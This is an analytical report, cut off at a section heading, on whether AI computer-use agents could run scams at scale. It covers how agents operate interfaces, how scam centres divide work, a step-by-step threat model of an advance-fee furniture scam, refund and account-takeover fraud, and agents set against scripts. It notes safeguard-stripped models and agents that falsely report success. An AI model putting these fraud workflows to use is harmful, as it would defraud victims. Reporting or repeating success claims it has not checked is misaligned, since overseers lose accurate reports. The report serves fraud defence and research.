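# Scams run at scale by AI agents that operate computers: the threat and the evidence

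## What are computer-use agents, and how do organised scams work?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by operating a computer, browser or phone through its interface, choosing each action from what it observes. If someone asks it to fill in an expense report, it opens the programs, reads the screen, clicks and types until it finishes or gets stuck. Running an online scam involves much of the same activity, such as opening accounts, sending messages, keeping up many conversations at once and steering victims from one app to another. The worry is that fraudsters could hand some or all of this work to agents and so reach far more people than their staff can now.

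Whether agents could run scams at scale and whether they are doing so are separate questions, but public discussion often mixes arguments, laboratory experiments and records of actual crime. Readers need some knowledge of how the agents and scams work to tell these apart.

### The agent loop

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents cope with manipulative web design, describes computer-use agents as systems that operate a computer as a human might. They typically use vision to see a page and reasoning to decide what to do.

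The language model in a computer-use agent controls the computer through a second program, which the developer supplies. *Computer use tool*, a developer guide from the AI company Anthropic, calls the process the "agent loop". A user sets a task, such as saving a picture of a cat to the desktop. The model responds with a request for an action, such as taking a screenshot or left-clicking at a certain point. The program performs the action on a real or virtual machine and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next request. The cycle repeats without further input from the user until the model responds without requesting an action or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

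In late October 2026, Anthropic's version offered 17 actions, including typing, scrolling, dragging, zooming in on small text and waiting for an application to load. The model can also request a short batch of actions, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The program runs them in order and stops at the first failure, and the model plans again from there.

An agent differs from a script, a conventional program that repeats fixed actions written in advance, because it repeatedly observes the screen. If a website moves its "submit" button, a script written for the old layout may click on empty space. An agent receives a picture of the new layout and can click the button in its new position. However, Anthropic warns developers that its model, Claude, sometimes continues as if an action had worked, without checking that it did.

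### Screenshots, page structure, phones and code

Agents differ in what they observe and how they act on it. When an agent works through screenshots, the model receives an image of the screen and returns coordinates. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, included a toy example in the developer guide it offered in late November 2026. The model receives a picture of a fictional parcel page, clicks "Show pickup details" and reports the locker number. In principle, this method works on anything displayed on a screen, but the model's mouse movements can fail on dropdown menus and scrollbars.

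Control through page structure doesn't require a picture of the screen. A web page consists of text and labelled parts, which a program can pass directly to the model. In OpenAI's companion example, a form for a visitor's badge, the model receives the page's text and a list of two elements, a text box labelled "Name" and a button labelled "Create badge". It returns instructions for the program to type "Mira" in the box and press the button, without using coordinates.

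Many products combine the two. The computer-use agent that GitHub (2026) added to its Copilot assistant reads both an app's accessible content and its visual appearance, so Mac users must grant two permissions, one for accessibility and one for screen recording. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own machines, takes both structural snapshots of web pages and screenshots, according to its documentation, *Browser control*.

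Phones offer a similar route through their accessibility functions, which exist so that, for instance, a screen reader can tell a blind user which buttons an app contains. The phone keeps a structured list of what is on display, called the accessibility tree. An agent with the right permissions can read that list and then tap, swipe or type. Binns (2026), in *OpenClaw and Moltbook*, quotes a post from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which an agent described using this method to open Google Maps on its user's phone as a test and then scroll through TikTok. The post is the agent's own account, so it is weak evidence about that particular phone, but the functions it lists are ordinary ones.

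An agent can also bypass the visible interface. It can type instructions to the operating system through a command line, or exchange data directly with a service through an application programming interface (API), a channel that one program provides for others. The programmer Simon Willison published the list of tools that one OpenClaw session reported having, which included shell commands, file editing and browser control. Command lines and APIs are usually faster than the visible interface. According to *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a help page for Anthropic's desktop product, Claude first tries a ready-made connection to a service such as Gmail or Slack, then a browser, and uses the screen only as a last resort. Fetching messages through the Slack connection takes seconds, while clicking through Slack on the screen takes much longer and goes wrong more often.

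Operating software through the screen is still useful for agents because much software has no API. GitHub says one reason for its computer-use feature is that some old programs have only a graphical interface.

An agent can also combine these methods within a single task. An earlier OpenAI product, ChatGPT agent, could open a page in a text browser, download a file, edit it from the command line and view the result in a visual browser, as VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. OpenAI now recommends having its GPT-6 Astra model write short pieces of code to control the mouse or browser, because one piece can contain many actions, with loops and conditions. This is close to writing a script, except that the model checks the result of each piece and writes the next one based on it.

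### What the public can use in late 2026

Anthropic was early to offer computer use, releasing a beta version in 2024 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). On 23 March 2026, it announced a preview for ordinary subscribers in its Cowork and Claude Code products (Anthropic, 2026, *Put Claude to work on your computer*). By mid-November, the feature was in beta for the Pro, Max and Ultra plans on macOS and Windows.

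OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, first for selected business customers and soon afterwards for paying subscribers. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, a post from the same month, OpenAI promised that the model could operate everyday applications, even those without an API. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model often fills out forms and moves between web pages at "superhuman speed". This is a vendor's launch-day description, and it is in tension with Anthropic's advice that working through the screen is slower than the alternatives.

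Google released computer use for browsers, mobile apps and desktops to developers in June 2026 (Abdullahi, 2026, *Gemini 3.5 Flash Gains Native Computer Use for Real-World AI Automation*). The consumer version followed on 19 November, when *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026) announced it for the Gemini app. It is for paid subscribers and works in a background window, according to *Gemini for Mac Can Now Use Desktop Apps and Websites for You* (Levytam, 2026).

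A single developer, Peter Steinberger, built OpenClaw as a weekend project and released it in November 2025. Anyone can take the code and change it. InfoQ, in *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026), reported a major new version in September 2026.

Computer-use agents are available, but in September 2026 Forlini judged that they were still not a mainstream part of how most people worked on a computer.

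The consumer products restrict what the agent can do. Claude asks for permission before it uses each application, and Anthropic blocks trading and cryptocurrency apps by default. Many such restraints are part of the software around the model, so a developer who builds the loop decides which of them to include. For example, Google offers businesses an optional setting that requires the user's confirmation before sensitive or irreversible actions (*Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*). These restraints are separate from whether the model itself declines a harmful request.

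### How an organised scam proceeds

Most organised scams have three stages. The scammers contact a possible victim, build enough trust for the victim to act on what they say, and then extract money. A fake parcel notice may combine all three in one text message, while a romance-baiting scam, which builds an emotional relationship and then steers the victim into a fake investment, takes weeks.

OpenAI described an ordinary case in *Romance-baiting scam* (2025), after banning a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that appeared to operate from Cambodia. The operators typically targeted men whose profiles suggested they were over 40, often in medical professions. They made first contact in public, using a social media account with pictures of a young woman, some apparently copied from real influencers. The account would reply to one of the man's posts, very often about golf and sometimes months or years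 old, and the reply tended to end in a question. If he answered, the exchange seems to have moved to direct messages.

Within a few days, the "woman" would suggest moving to a more private messaging app, perhaps saying she did not trust social media. The messages grew affectionate, then intimate. She answered requests for photos with excuses.

She then boasted of large profits from currencies, cryptocurrency or gold, which she often credited to the advice of a relative in finance, and offered to guide him through the same investments. The scammers talked the victim into transferring money to a trading app and praised his growing gains. When he tried to withdraw them, they gave another excuse, such as a fee he had to pay first. This fee is a small advance-fee scam within the larger one, since the victim pays for something that never arrives. Trust-building and extraction overlapped, because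 the invented biographies typically mentioned from the outset that the woman dabbled in online investment.

Much of this effort failed. Some posts drew no response, and some targets called the operators scammers or told them to go away. Other conversations included references to individual transactions of thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not see whether those transactions took place, but it took the references as a sign that at least some of the frauds succeeded.

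Meta had identified related activity that seemed to come from a newly established scam compound in Cambodia. A scam centre is an organised workplace where many workers, often trafficked people, run online scams. OpenAI's evidence covers what the operators typed and shows little about how they divided the work, but such centres usually divide it roughly as follows. Junior workers run the fake profiles and type the messages, following a prepared story in many chats at once. Supervisors hand out targets, watch the conversations, and may bring in a more experienced colleague when a target might make a large payment. Some centres employ people to appear in photos or video calls when a target insists on seeing a face. Technical staff supply the accounts and maintain the fake trading platform. Launderers, who may work for a different organisation, collect the payments through cryptocurrency or through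 money mules, people who receive stolen money in their bank or payment accounts and pass it on. Centres differ, and one person may hold several of these jobs. Researchers have interviewed insiders about the work, and their accounts are relevant to judging which parts an agent could take over.

### Four kinds of AI involvement

Scammers can use AI at several points in such an operation, and the choice of point makes a large difference. The table separates four kinds of use. The drafting example comes from OpenAI's case, and the other three are illustrations set in the same sort of scam.

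| Kind | What the AI system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Writes or translates text that people send | Operators have ChatGPT translate their side of a chat from Chinese into Japanese |
| Conversing | Exchanges messages with targets itself | A chatbot with access to a messaging account answers a target overnight, while no worker reads along |
| Building | Writes the scam's software or websites | A model writes the code for a trading app that displays invented profits |
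| Operating | Acts through a computer's interface | An agent opens a browser, finds a post about golf and leaves a comment from a fake profile |

A model that drafts messages can produce the same words as one that converses with targets, but a person reads each draft and decides whether to send it. The number of conversations therefore still depends on the number of workers, even if the model helps each of them work faster or write in a language they do not speak. A model that converses loosens that limit because no one has to review each message.

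Operating is independent of both. A chatbot can hold a conversation through an API without using a screen, and an agent can fill in registration forms without communicating with a victim. People may also still carry out some steps of a scam in which an agent operates a computer. In end-to-end operation, an agent would carry a scam from first contact to payment, with no person doing any of the steps. This would require the agent to both converse and operate, over weeks in the case of romance-baiting.

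The common label "AI-enabled fraud" covers all of this because it is accurate if AI played any part in the scheme. Those who apply it have rarely seen the whole scheme. OpenAI could read what the operators typed into ChatGPT and what came back, but it could not fully see where the chat messages went. Its conclusion that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to translate continuing chats is a well-supported inference from the form of their requests. A messaging platform can observe an account's behaviour, but a sentence that a worker pasted in looks the same as one that a program sent. The victim sees only the conversation, and the victim's bank sees a transfer that its customer approved. None of these observers is well placed to tell drafting from conversing, or a worker at a keyboard from an agent in a browser, so reports that rely on one of them tend to use the broad term.

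## How could agents run a scam from a computer?

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they can already do and what they still need. For agent-run scams, it has to examine each step, because if agents do nine-tenths of the work and a person does the rest, that person's time may limit how large the scam can grow.

In a small advance-fee scam, for example, someone lists patio furniture for free on a site such as Facebook Marketplace. When a buyer writes, the seller offers to deliver it for about $70, payable in advance through a payment app, and never does. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had AI models play this seller in 1,200 simulated conversations, but tested only the conversation. Squire notes that a working scam also needs a real listing, an account that survives the site's moderation and a way to move the money. A computer-use agent could do some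 of that work.

### The attackers

OpenAI has banned scammers ranging from lone individuals to persistent operations with likely links to organised crime, according to its *Scam operations* (2025). Considering lone novices, small skilled groups and scam centres separately makes agent-run scams easier to understand.

The novice wants quick money and can write messages and open an account or two, but can't build software or launder large sums. A consumer agent would save this person time but wouldn't make new scams possible for them, since anyone can post a furniture listing by hand, and INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) already describes the barriers to entering fraud as low.

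A small skilled group wants a steady income without hiring staff. It can write scripts, build its own agent loop and buy stolen data, but it has too few people to chat with hundreds of targets. Agents could handle those chats, so this group may gain the most relative to what it can do now.

A scam centre already has the labour to run scams. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders and maps one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. About 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built trust. The other 13% handled strategy, laundering, technical systems and the final extraction of money. A centre wants to make more money from each worker's time, and would benefit from having fewer people in a building that police can raid. However, its managers would be replacing a system that already makes money, and insiders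 said that trafficked labour still cost less than model use.

These attackers share suppliers, so they can buy abilities they lack. A novice with some money can rent part of what a scam centre has. INTERPOL describes criminal marketplaces that sell phishing tools, fake trading platforms, chatbots and laundering services. In one pattern, networks in Eastern Europe sold phishing kits to groups running scam centres in Southeast Asia, which then used networks in South Asia to launder the proceeds.

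### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on a company's servers, where the company can monitor requests and close accounts. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it privately, where its developer can't monitor its use.

A novice would probably use a hosted model, because an ordinary subscription includes a working agent. The fraud-prevention company Transmit Security forecasts in *Will Fraudsters Use AI Agents Against Web Applications?* that hosted agents will be common among less technical criminals but unreliable as long-term infrastructure, since providers can suspend them. But suspension may take a while. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes criminal hacking operations that relied on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for several weeks.

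Some criminals may not know which kind of model they are using. Google found that underground services such as Xanthorox claim to run independent models but rely on commercial ones with their safeguards bypassed. A customer's requests may still go to a company that monitors them.

A skilled group can choose which kind of model to use, and the choice affects how much help it gets. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute put fixed series of questions about fraud to 14 models. They wrote the questions for three types of attacker: an individual with little technical skill, an individual with programming or security knowledge, and an organised group. The usefulness of the answers depended far more on the model than on the type of attacker. The gap between the largest and smallest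 estimated effects was 4.82 for models and 0.35 for attackers, on the same statistical scale. Models retrained to remove their safeguards gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of answers, compared with 5.6% across all the models. The study tested only text answers, so it doesn't show how well an agent would have acted on them.

Running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware. Transmit Security expects most fraudsters to reach the largest ones through a hosting provider and to use smaller ones to fill in forms or keep track of accounts. It predicts that fraudsters will combine a strong commercial model for planning, a small local model for routine work and scripts for predictable steps. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious users may already use different models at different points in their work.

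Scam centres could probably afford either kind. In the 34 interviews that Gressel and colleagues conducted from late 2024, every insider reported using ChatGPT daily. Managers forbade Chinese models because they feared government surveillance. That fear makes less sense for a model downloaded to the centre's own machines than for a hosted service, so it may not keep centres away from open-weight models for long.

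### From a fake profile to a payment

The table breaks the furniture scam into steps. The last column is a judgement about where people would probably still be involved, since nobody has published a record of agents running this scam from beginning to end.

| Step | In the furniture scam | Kind of work | Outside input | Where a person probably remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing identities and accounts | Set up a seller's profile and post the listing | Computer operation | Phone number, photos, sometimes an identity document | Identity checks |
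| Finding targets | Wait for buyers to write | Very little of either | The site's audience | Choosing the item and the area |
| Making contact | Answer the first question about the furniture | Conversation, plus opening the inbox | A working account | Probably nowhere |
| Keeping records | Note each buyer's address, delivery day and fee | Computer operation | Somewhere to store the notes | Occasional checks |
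| Moving between apps | Send the buyer to a payment app | Both | An account on the second app | Replacing blocked accounts |
| Steering to payment | Agree the fee and answer doubts | Conversation | Payment details to give the buyer | Unusual or valuable targets |
| Receiving the money | Confirm the payment and pass it on | Computer operation | A bank or payment account | The account holder, and any launderer |

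To prepare an account, the agent would open a sign-up page, fill in the form and correct any entry that the site rejected. It would then upload photos, write a listing and check that it had appeared. Transmit Security expects agents to handle many account applications at once and pass the difficult ones to a person.

Some steps in a scam need more than a computer, such as a phone that receives a confirmation code or a face for an identity check. Criminals can buy synthetic media for some of these steps, and INTERPOL reports "synthetic identity kits" with video avatars and cloned voices. They can also hire people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 job adverts on RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace launched in February 2026 where agents can hire people. Eight adverts sought help with account fraud, such as the mass creation of email accounts, and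 one sought help with one-time passcodes. About a third of the 303 adverts came through channels built for software, although a person may have been directing that software. Advertisers had filled only a small share of the places on offer. The adverts are good evidence of demand for human help, but weak evidence that agents obtained it.

The scammer rarely has to search for targets with the furniture listing, because people who want free furniture reply to it. In other scams, the scammer has to search for people or advertise. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists replies to social media posts, cold text messages, fake recruitment messages and social media ads as ways to reach them. An agent could search a site, read profiles and copy promising names into a list.

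Scammers keep selecting targets after the first reply. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that scam-centre workers ask early on about a target's age, job, family and investment experience, and that the team then decides whether to continue. Workers drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. A person could set the same rule for an agent to apply. But workers need the rule because their time is scarce. If an agent costs little to run, the scammer can keep it talking to people whom a worker would have dropped.

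A script can make the first contact by sending the same text to thousands of numbers. An agent is more useful once people answer, because their answers differ. In the furniture scam, it would open the inbox, read the buyer's question and reply. Ordinary products already do this for honest sellers. *Meta AI Shares Seller's Address* (Kinchlow, 2026) reported that Meta's Muse AI arranged a Marketplace deal and gave out the seller's pickup address, and that the buyer then turned up unexpectedly. A dishonest seller could use the same function, with the same risk that the agent would make commitments nobody had checked.

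Records matter more as conversations multiply. A seller who has promised the same patio set to 40 buyers must remember which delivery day each accepted. An agent could keep this in a spreadsheet, reading a buyer's row before each reply and updating it afterwards. Longer scams produce more text than a model can take in at once. For a week-long experiment with volunteers, Gressel and colleagues built software that summarised each day's chat and gave the model those summaries along with the 20 latest messages.

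OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network near Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to draft internal announcements and translate messages between staff. Its members also kept lists of workers' debts and disciplinary fines. An agent could take over much of this administration without writing to a victim.

To move a promising target to an encrypted app, beyond the first platform's safeguards, an agent would open the second app, add the contact and link the new chat to the old record. It would need another account there, which the app might ban. In a case OpenAI published, WhatsApp banned one network's fake investment groups, and the operators used ChatGPT to write an excuse telling targets that a competitor had falsely reported the groups. The operation also has to replace any accounts it loses. The furniture scam largely avoids this problem because the chat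 can stay on the site and only the payment happens elsewhere.

Getting the buyer to pay is done almost entirely through conversation. The seller agrees a delivery day, gives the payment details and perhaps offers to take half in advance if the buyer hesitates. In romance-baiting, scam centres leave this step to senior specialists because, insiders told Gressel and colleagues, it requires improvisation and a mistake could waste weeks of preparation. A failed furniture chat costs the scammer $70 at most, so there is much less reason to use a specialist. The amount at stake in each conversation may therefore matter more than the difficulty of the task in deciding which steps people still handle.

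Once the buyer has paid, the agent would check the payment app, match the payment to a name in its records and transfer the money onwards. It needs an account that doesn't lead police straight to the scammer, and this often belongs to a money mule. According to Quinn's *AI Fraud Surges 500% as Criminals Supercharge Operations*, the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs warns that agents can split stolen cryptocurrency across dozens of addresses before a person notices anything unusual. Its example of speed is the theft from the exchange Bybit, after which criminals used "automated tools and scripts" to launder at least $160 million within 48 hours. This example doesn't show that the laundering required an agent.

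### One worker, a few supervisors or none

Criminals could combine people and agents in several ways. Depending on the arrangement, "scale" can mean more targets, more time for each target or more kinds of scam.

In the simplest arrangement, one agent helps one worker. The agent posts the furniture listing, updates the records and drafts replies, while the worker reads each chat and decides what to send. Workers in scam centres already paste victims' messages into ChatGPT and copy back the answers, and an agent would remove the copying and pasting. Gressel and colleagues also heard of small trials in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once. They classed such automation as "emerging", meaning that fewer than 35% of the 34 insiders mentioned it.

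The worker can use the saved time to have longer, more attentive conversations, or to try a kind of scam that used to require knowing another language. The worker can also take on more targets, until there are too many chats to follow.

A few people could supervise many agents. The agents would handle routine listings and chats and ask for help when a site required an unfamiliar check or a buyer became suspicious. Software may also do some of the supervising, which could leave fewer decisions for people. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) describes a "supervisor-worker" design in which one part of an AI system plans and other parts carry out specialised tasks.

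Transmit Security forecasts that agents under human supervision will be the main pattern during 2026 and 2027, and argues that fraud becomes more scalable once one person can oversee dozens or hundreds of them. Whether one person can do so depends on how often the agents need help. For illustration, a supervisor who works eight hours a day and spends five minutes on each problem can handle 96 problems a day. That is enough to cover 960 furniture chats if one in ten needs help, but only 192 if half do. A modest improvement in the agents' reliability could therefore let them reach many more targets without another supervisor.

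Supervision can also move the bottleneck to the remaining human staff. If agents took over all the contact and trust-building in the Myanmar division, they would do the work of about 260 people. The other 40 or so would still have to deal with every victim who was ready to invest. Doubling the number of trusting victims would not double the takings unless these specialists worked faster or left the smaller payments to the agents.

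In a fully unsupervised scam, an operator would set up many agents, give them a goal and collect the money. The agents would have to carry out every step of the scam themselves. Other people could still be involved before and after, by selling accounts to the operator or lending their names to bank accounts. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that also plans the crime and hires people for the physical tasks.

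The furniture scam suits this arrangement better than most scams because it is short and repetitive, and a failed attempt loses the scammer little. Romance-baiting is a poor fit. Gressel and colleagues had received no reports of agents fully automating its trust-building stage or the whole scam, although they expected automation to spread.

An operator who didn't have to supervise the agents could run hundreds of listings, let each chat continue for as long as the buyer kept answering, and easily test new stories. The supply of usable accounts would then limit growth more than human attention would. Errors would also spread with nobody watching. If an agent recorded the wrong payment details, every copy using that record might send buyers to an account the operator didn't control. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists other limits on agent-run fraud, including unconvincing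 personas, communication delays and access to the infrastructure for delivering messages.

Some claims that AI agents already commit fraud unsupervised are based on evidence of extortion. INTERPOL writes that agents can "autonomously plan and execute entire fraud schemes" and cites a report from Anthropic as its example, but the steps it lists include breaking into computer systems, choosing valuable data and calculating a ransom. These are steps in extortion, where the attacker gains power over the victim by stealing data and doesn't need to win anyone's trust. Transmit Security cites INTERPOL's assessment as evidence that the transition to fraud agents has begun, so the two sources don't support the claim independently.

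The ransomware case in Pal (2026), *AI agent reportedly carried out an entire ransomware attack on its own*, has the same limitation. Security researchers reported that the agent adapted to failures and completed the intrusion with minimal human intervention. This is relevant to operating a scam, where an agent must also recover when a page or a login fails, but it is little evidence of whether an agent could pass identity checks or keep up a false persona. Transmit Security expects scams to become more autonomous in well-understood workflows between 2027 and 2029, with unattended fraud appearing first on services that have weak identity controls. The company sells fraud defences and gives no method for deriving these dates.

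### Refunds, stolen accounts and false job applications

Fraud against companies often needs little conversation, so it suits computer-use agents better. Suppose someone orders patio furniture from an online shop, receives it and claims it never came. An agent could find the order, complete the refund form, attach supporting material and return to the page when the shop asked a question. Transmit Security forecasts that agents will make this kind of abuse cheaper across many accounts but won't invent new forms of it. The fraudster would still need customer accounts, payment cards and people to receive the goods. A shop that judges each claim separately may not notice that one operator is behind hundreds of them.

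In account takeover, a criminal gains control of someone else's account. INTERPOL describes a South American group that used stolen personal data to transfer victims' phone numbers, intercepted their security codes, changed delivery addresses and ordered new credit cards. An agent could change the addresses and order the cards on screen. People would still have to forge fingerprints with laser equipment, as the group's technician did, and turn the stolen credit into goods and cash, as its shopkeepers did.

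It is hard to tell from a website's traffic whether an agent is operating the browser. The security company HUMAN observed activity that resembled carding, the testing of stolen card details, through an AI browser named Comet. But HUMAN Security's *AI-Powered Fraud* (2026) also says that attackers sometimes use such browsers without their agent features, because websites tend to trust sessions from a real browser. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has warned about attacks that abuse trusted business processes to trigger unauthorised payments, but the role of agents in these is also unclear. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) calls them "AI-assisted", a label that is as broad as "AI-enabled fraud" and doesn't show that an agent operated a payment system.

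False job applications involve more conversation, though most of it comes late. The applicant uses a false identity to get a salary or access to the employer's systems. An agent could search for vacancies, fill in application forms, adapt a CV to each advert and keep track of the replies. The interview then requires a face and a voice. Mehta and Deshkumar found four adverts seeking people to stand in for someone else professionally. One sought a native English speaker for every interview stage and for daily contact with the team afterwards. Agents might send thousands of applications, but the stand-ins' time would still limit the number of interviews, unless synthetic video could replace them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also includes cases of deceptive employment schemes.

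Companies can't simply block every agent, because honest customers use them too. Between July and September 2026, more than 65% of the customers of Arkose Labs, a security company, encountered AI agents on protected steps such as logins, registrations and checkouts, according to *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026). In 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions, the agent provided no verified identity. A shop that sees an agent filling in a refund form may therefore be unable to tell directly whether it works for a customer or a fraudster. A customer's own agent can also become a target for fraud.

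## What do agents add to existing scam automation?

Fraudsters automated much of their work long before computer-use agents existed. To judge what agents add, it is therefore useful to compare them with the tools and staff that fraudsters already have.

### Scam automation before agents

Bulk messaging is the simplest kind of scam automation. A short program sends the same text to every email address or phone number on a list, perhaps with the recipient's name inserted. Sending another thousand messages costs very little, so the scam can be profitable even if hardly anyone answers.

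In credential stuffing, a script tries stolen email addresses and passwords on many other websites. This works because people reuse passwords. It takes no judgement, since each login either succeeds or fails. A phishing kit is a ready-made copy of a login page, such as a bank's, with code that collects whatever victims type. Sign-up scripts fill in registration forms to create the accounts that other scams use up.

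Many criminals buy or rent these tools. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how developers first sold hacking tools, then sold help using them, and eventually found it more profitable to rent out both together. A few low-paid employees with almost no technical skill could then run some kinds of crime.

Many sites tried to limit automated sign-up by sending a code to the user's phone. Criminals got around this with SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards and let a computer use their numbers. In Operation SIMCARTEL on 10 October 2025, police closed a Latvian business that rented out such numbers. According to the State Police of Latvia's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru, kas izmantota tiešsaistes krāpšanās*, officers seized 1,200 devices containing 40,000 SIM cards. Customers could use numbers from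 more than 80 countries to register anonymously with over 160 online services. Investigators estimated that the business had helped to create about 50 million accounts, too many to register by hand, so scripts probably created most of them.

Europol, the EU's police agency, said in a release quoted by CyberScoop that the accounts hid criminals' identities and locations. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports that some criminals used them to feign interest in second-hand goods and send the sellers links to fake websites. Others wrote to parents on WhatsApp, posing as a son or daughter with a new phone number and an urgent bill. Investigators had found at least 3,200 victims in Austria and Latvia, who lost nearly €5 million in total.

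The trade continued after the arrests. In late September 2026, Latvian police seized another 150 devices with about 4,450 active SIM cards in Riga, according to Daily Baltic's *Latvian police seize 150 devices in SIM-card scheme probe* (2026). The trade also depends on some manual work. In a Lithuanian case from October 2025, the suspects allegedly travelled around Europe buying SIM cards in bulk (Vilnius police's *Vilnius Criminal Police Operation Strikes SIM Box Network*).

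Spammers then added language models to their scripts. In 2025, SentinelOne's *AkiraBot* described a program that advertised a dubious service for raising a website's search ranking. 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web With SEO Spam* called the service a scam and put its price at about $30 a month. AkiraBot copied text from a business's website and gave it to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with a template for the message. It then posted the model's message through the site's contact form or support chat. Each message mentioned what the business did, so spam filters had no fixed wording to match. The program targeted more than 420,000 web domains and posted on at least 80,000.

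AkiraBot could send personalised first messages at scale without a computer-use agent. A language model wrote the text, while fixed code found each website's form and submitted it. SentinelOne found separate versions for websites built with Shopify, GoDaddy and Wix. Nothing in its report suggests that the program answered replies.

### A registration form gains a step

A script usually finds a button or text box through a locator, such as the element's name in the page's code. If the site's developer changes that name, the locator no longer works, even though the button looks the same to visitors.

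Companies know this problem well because they use scripts to test their own websites. *ReproBreak* (Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 cases in which developers had changed a locator in a test. Restoring the old locator made the test fail in 449 of them. The paper also cites an earlier analysis that attributed 73.6% of 1,065 test failures to fragile locators. AkiraBot used Selenium, a tool that many companies use for such tests, so scam scripts probably break in the same way.

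Suppose a script registers accounts on a small classifieds site. It fills in a name, an email address and a password, presses "Create account" and waits for the welcome page. Then the site adds a second page with a question about what the user plans to sell. The script presses the button as before, but the welcome page doesn't appear. Depending on how it was written, the script either stops with an error or records an account that doesn't exist and starts on the next. Every registration fails until someone notices and adds a line or two of code to answer the new question.

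An agent looks at the screen again after pressing the button. It finds a question that its instructions didn't mention, chooses "furniture", presses "Continue" and reaches the welcome page, all without anyone having to foresee the change. But if the new page asks for a code sent by text message, the agent needs a working phone number, just as the script does.

The agent also has to repeat its reasoning for every account, which adds to the cost each time. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared a script with an agent on a harmless task, fetching medical reports from a laboratory's website. The script took 16 seconds per patient and the agent 207. Each report cost $0.030 with the script and $0.187 with the agent. The script also made slightly fewer mistakes about which reports to collect. However, the site's layout didn't change during the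 study, which suited the script, and the agent used a small model.

If those prices applied to the classifieds site, 1,000 registrations would cost $30 with a script and $187 with an agent. A fraudster who could get a broken script repaired for less than $157 would save money by keeping it. For 20 registrations, the agent would cost only about $3 more than the script, which is less than almost any repair. Whether the agent is cheaper therefore depends on how often the page changes and how many accounts the fraudster registers between changes.

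### Changing and unfamiliar sites

Transmit Security's *What AI Agents Give Cybercriminals and Fraudsters That Traditional Automation Could Not* argues that small changes to a website may no longer stop automated fraud. But the company acknowledges that none of the abilities it lists is entirely new, because skilled groups already do the same things with staff and specialised software.

Experiments on harmless sites support the claim only in part. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) had agents learn procedures on one version of a website and then apply them to a changed version. With one method, the success rate fell from 54% to 42%. When unexpected pop-ups also blocked the page, much like the new step in the registration form, it fell to 16%. The agents used models from 2025, so the best models of late 2026 would probably do better. Even a 16% success rate is better than that of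 a script with no rule for the pop-up, which gets stuck every time.

Agents can also fail without stopping. *StressWeb* tested them on deliberately disturbed pages. In one setting, 97% of runs included the same action twice in a row, compared with 58% on undisturbed pages (*StressWeb* (2026)). Some agents gave up early and confidently reported success. A fraudster using such an agent might end up with a list of accounts that don't exist, as with the careless script. The agent's errors may be harder to find than the script's because they can differ between runs.

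A low-paid worker would handle a new question on a form more reliably than a script or an agent, but couldn't do so a thousand times in an afternoon. A repaired script can, so on a site large enough to justify the repair, the agent is mainly useful in the hours or days before someone fixes the script.

The case for agents is stronger on unfamiliar sites, because a script's author has to prepare for each kind of site in advance. AkiraBot still reached hundreds of thousands of sites that its operator had probably never looked at. Small businesses tend to build their websites with the same few services, and one version of the program could cover every site built with a given service. Agents add more when the sites have little in common, as with 40 local classifieds sites that each have their own form and a few hundred users.

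Agents still do better on some layouts than on others. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested them on a wiki, a news site and a shop, each rebuilt in six styles from different periods of the web. One small model scored between 3% and 21%, depending on the style, when it worked from screenshots with the clickable elements marked, and between 20% and 28% when it read the page's code instead. People scored about 97%. Training can even make an agent more dependent on a particular layout, as a script is. Another small model, trained only on the oldest style, scored 10% on a modern one, compared with 19% before training.

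Fraudsters can combine scripts and agents. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes a system in which an agent completes a task once and saves its actions as a program. Later runs replay the program 8.5 to 13 times faster, without calling the model at each step. The program checks the screen before each action and returns control to the agent if something looks wrong. On the classifieds site, the program would handle registrations until the new question appeared, and the agent would then answer it and save an updated program. *AutoRPA* (2026) reports that AI-written scripts produced by a similar method took less than half as long as the agents they came from and used 18.6% as many tokens, the units of text by which model providers usually charge.

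In this arrangement, the agent does the job of the developer who used to repair the script. That could matter to a small group without a programmer. It also means much of an "agent-run" operation might consist of ordinary scripts.

### Conversation, memory and skill

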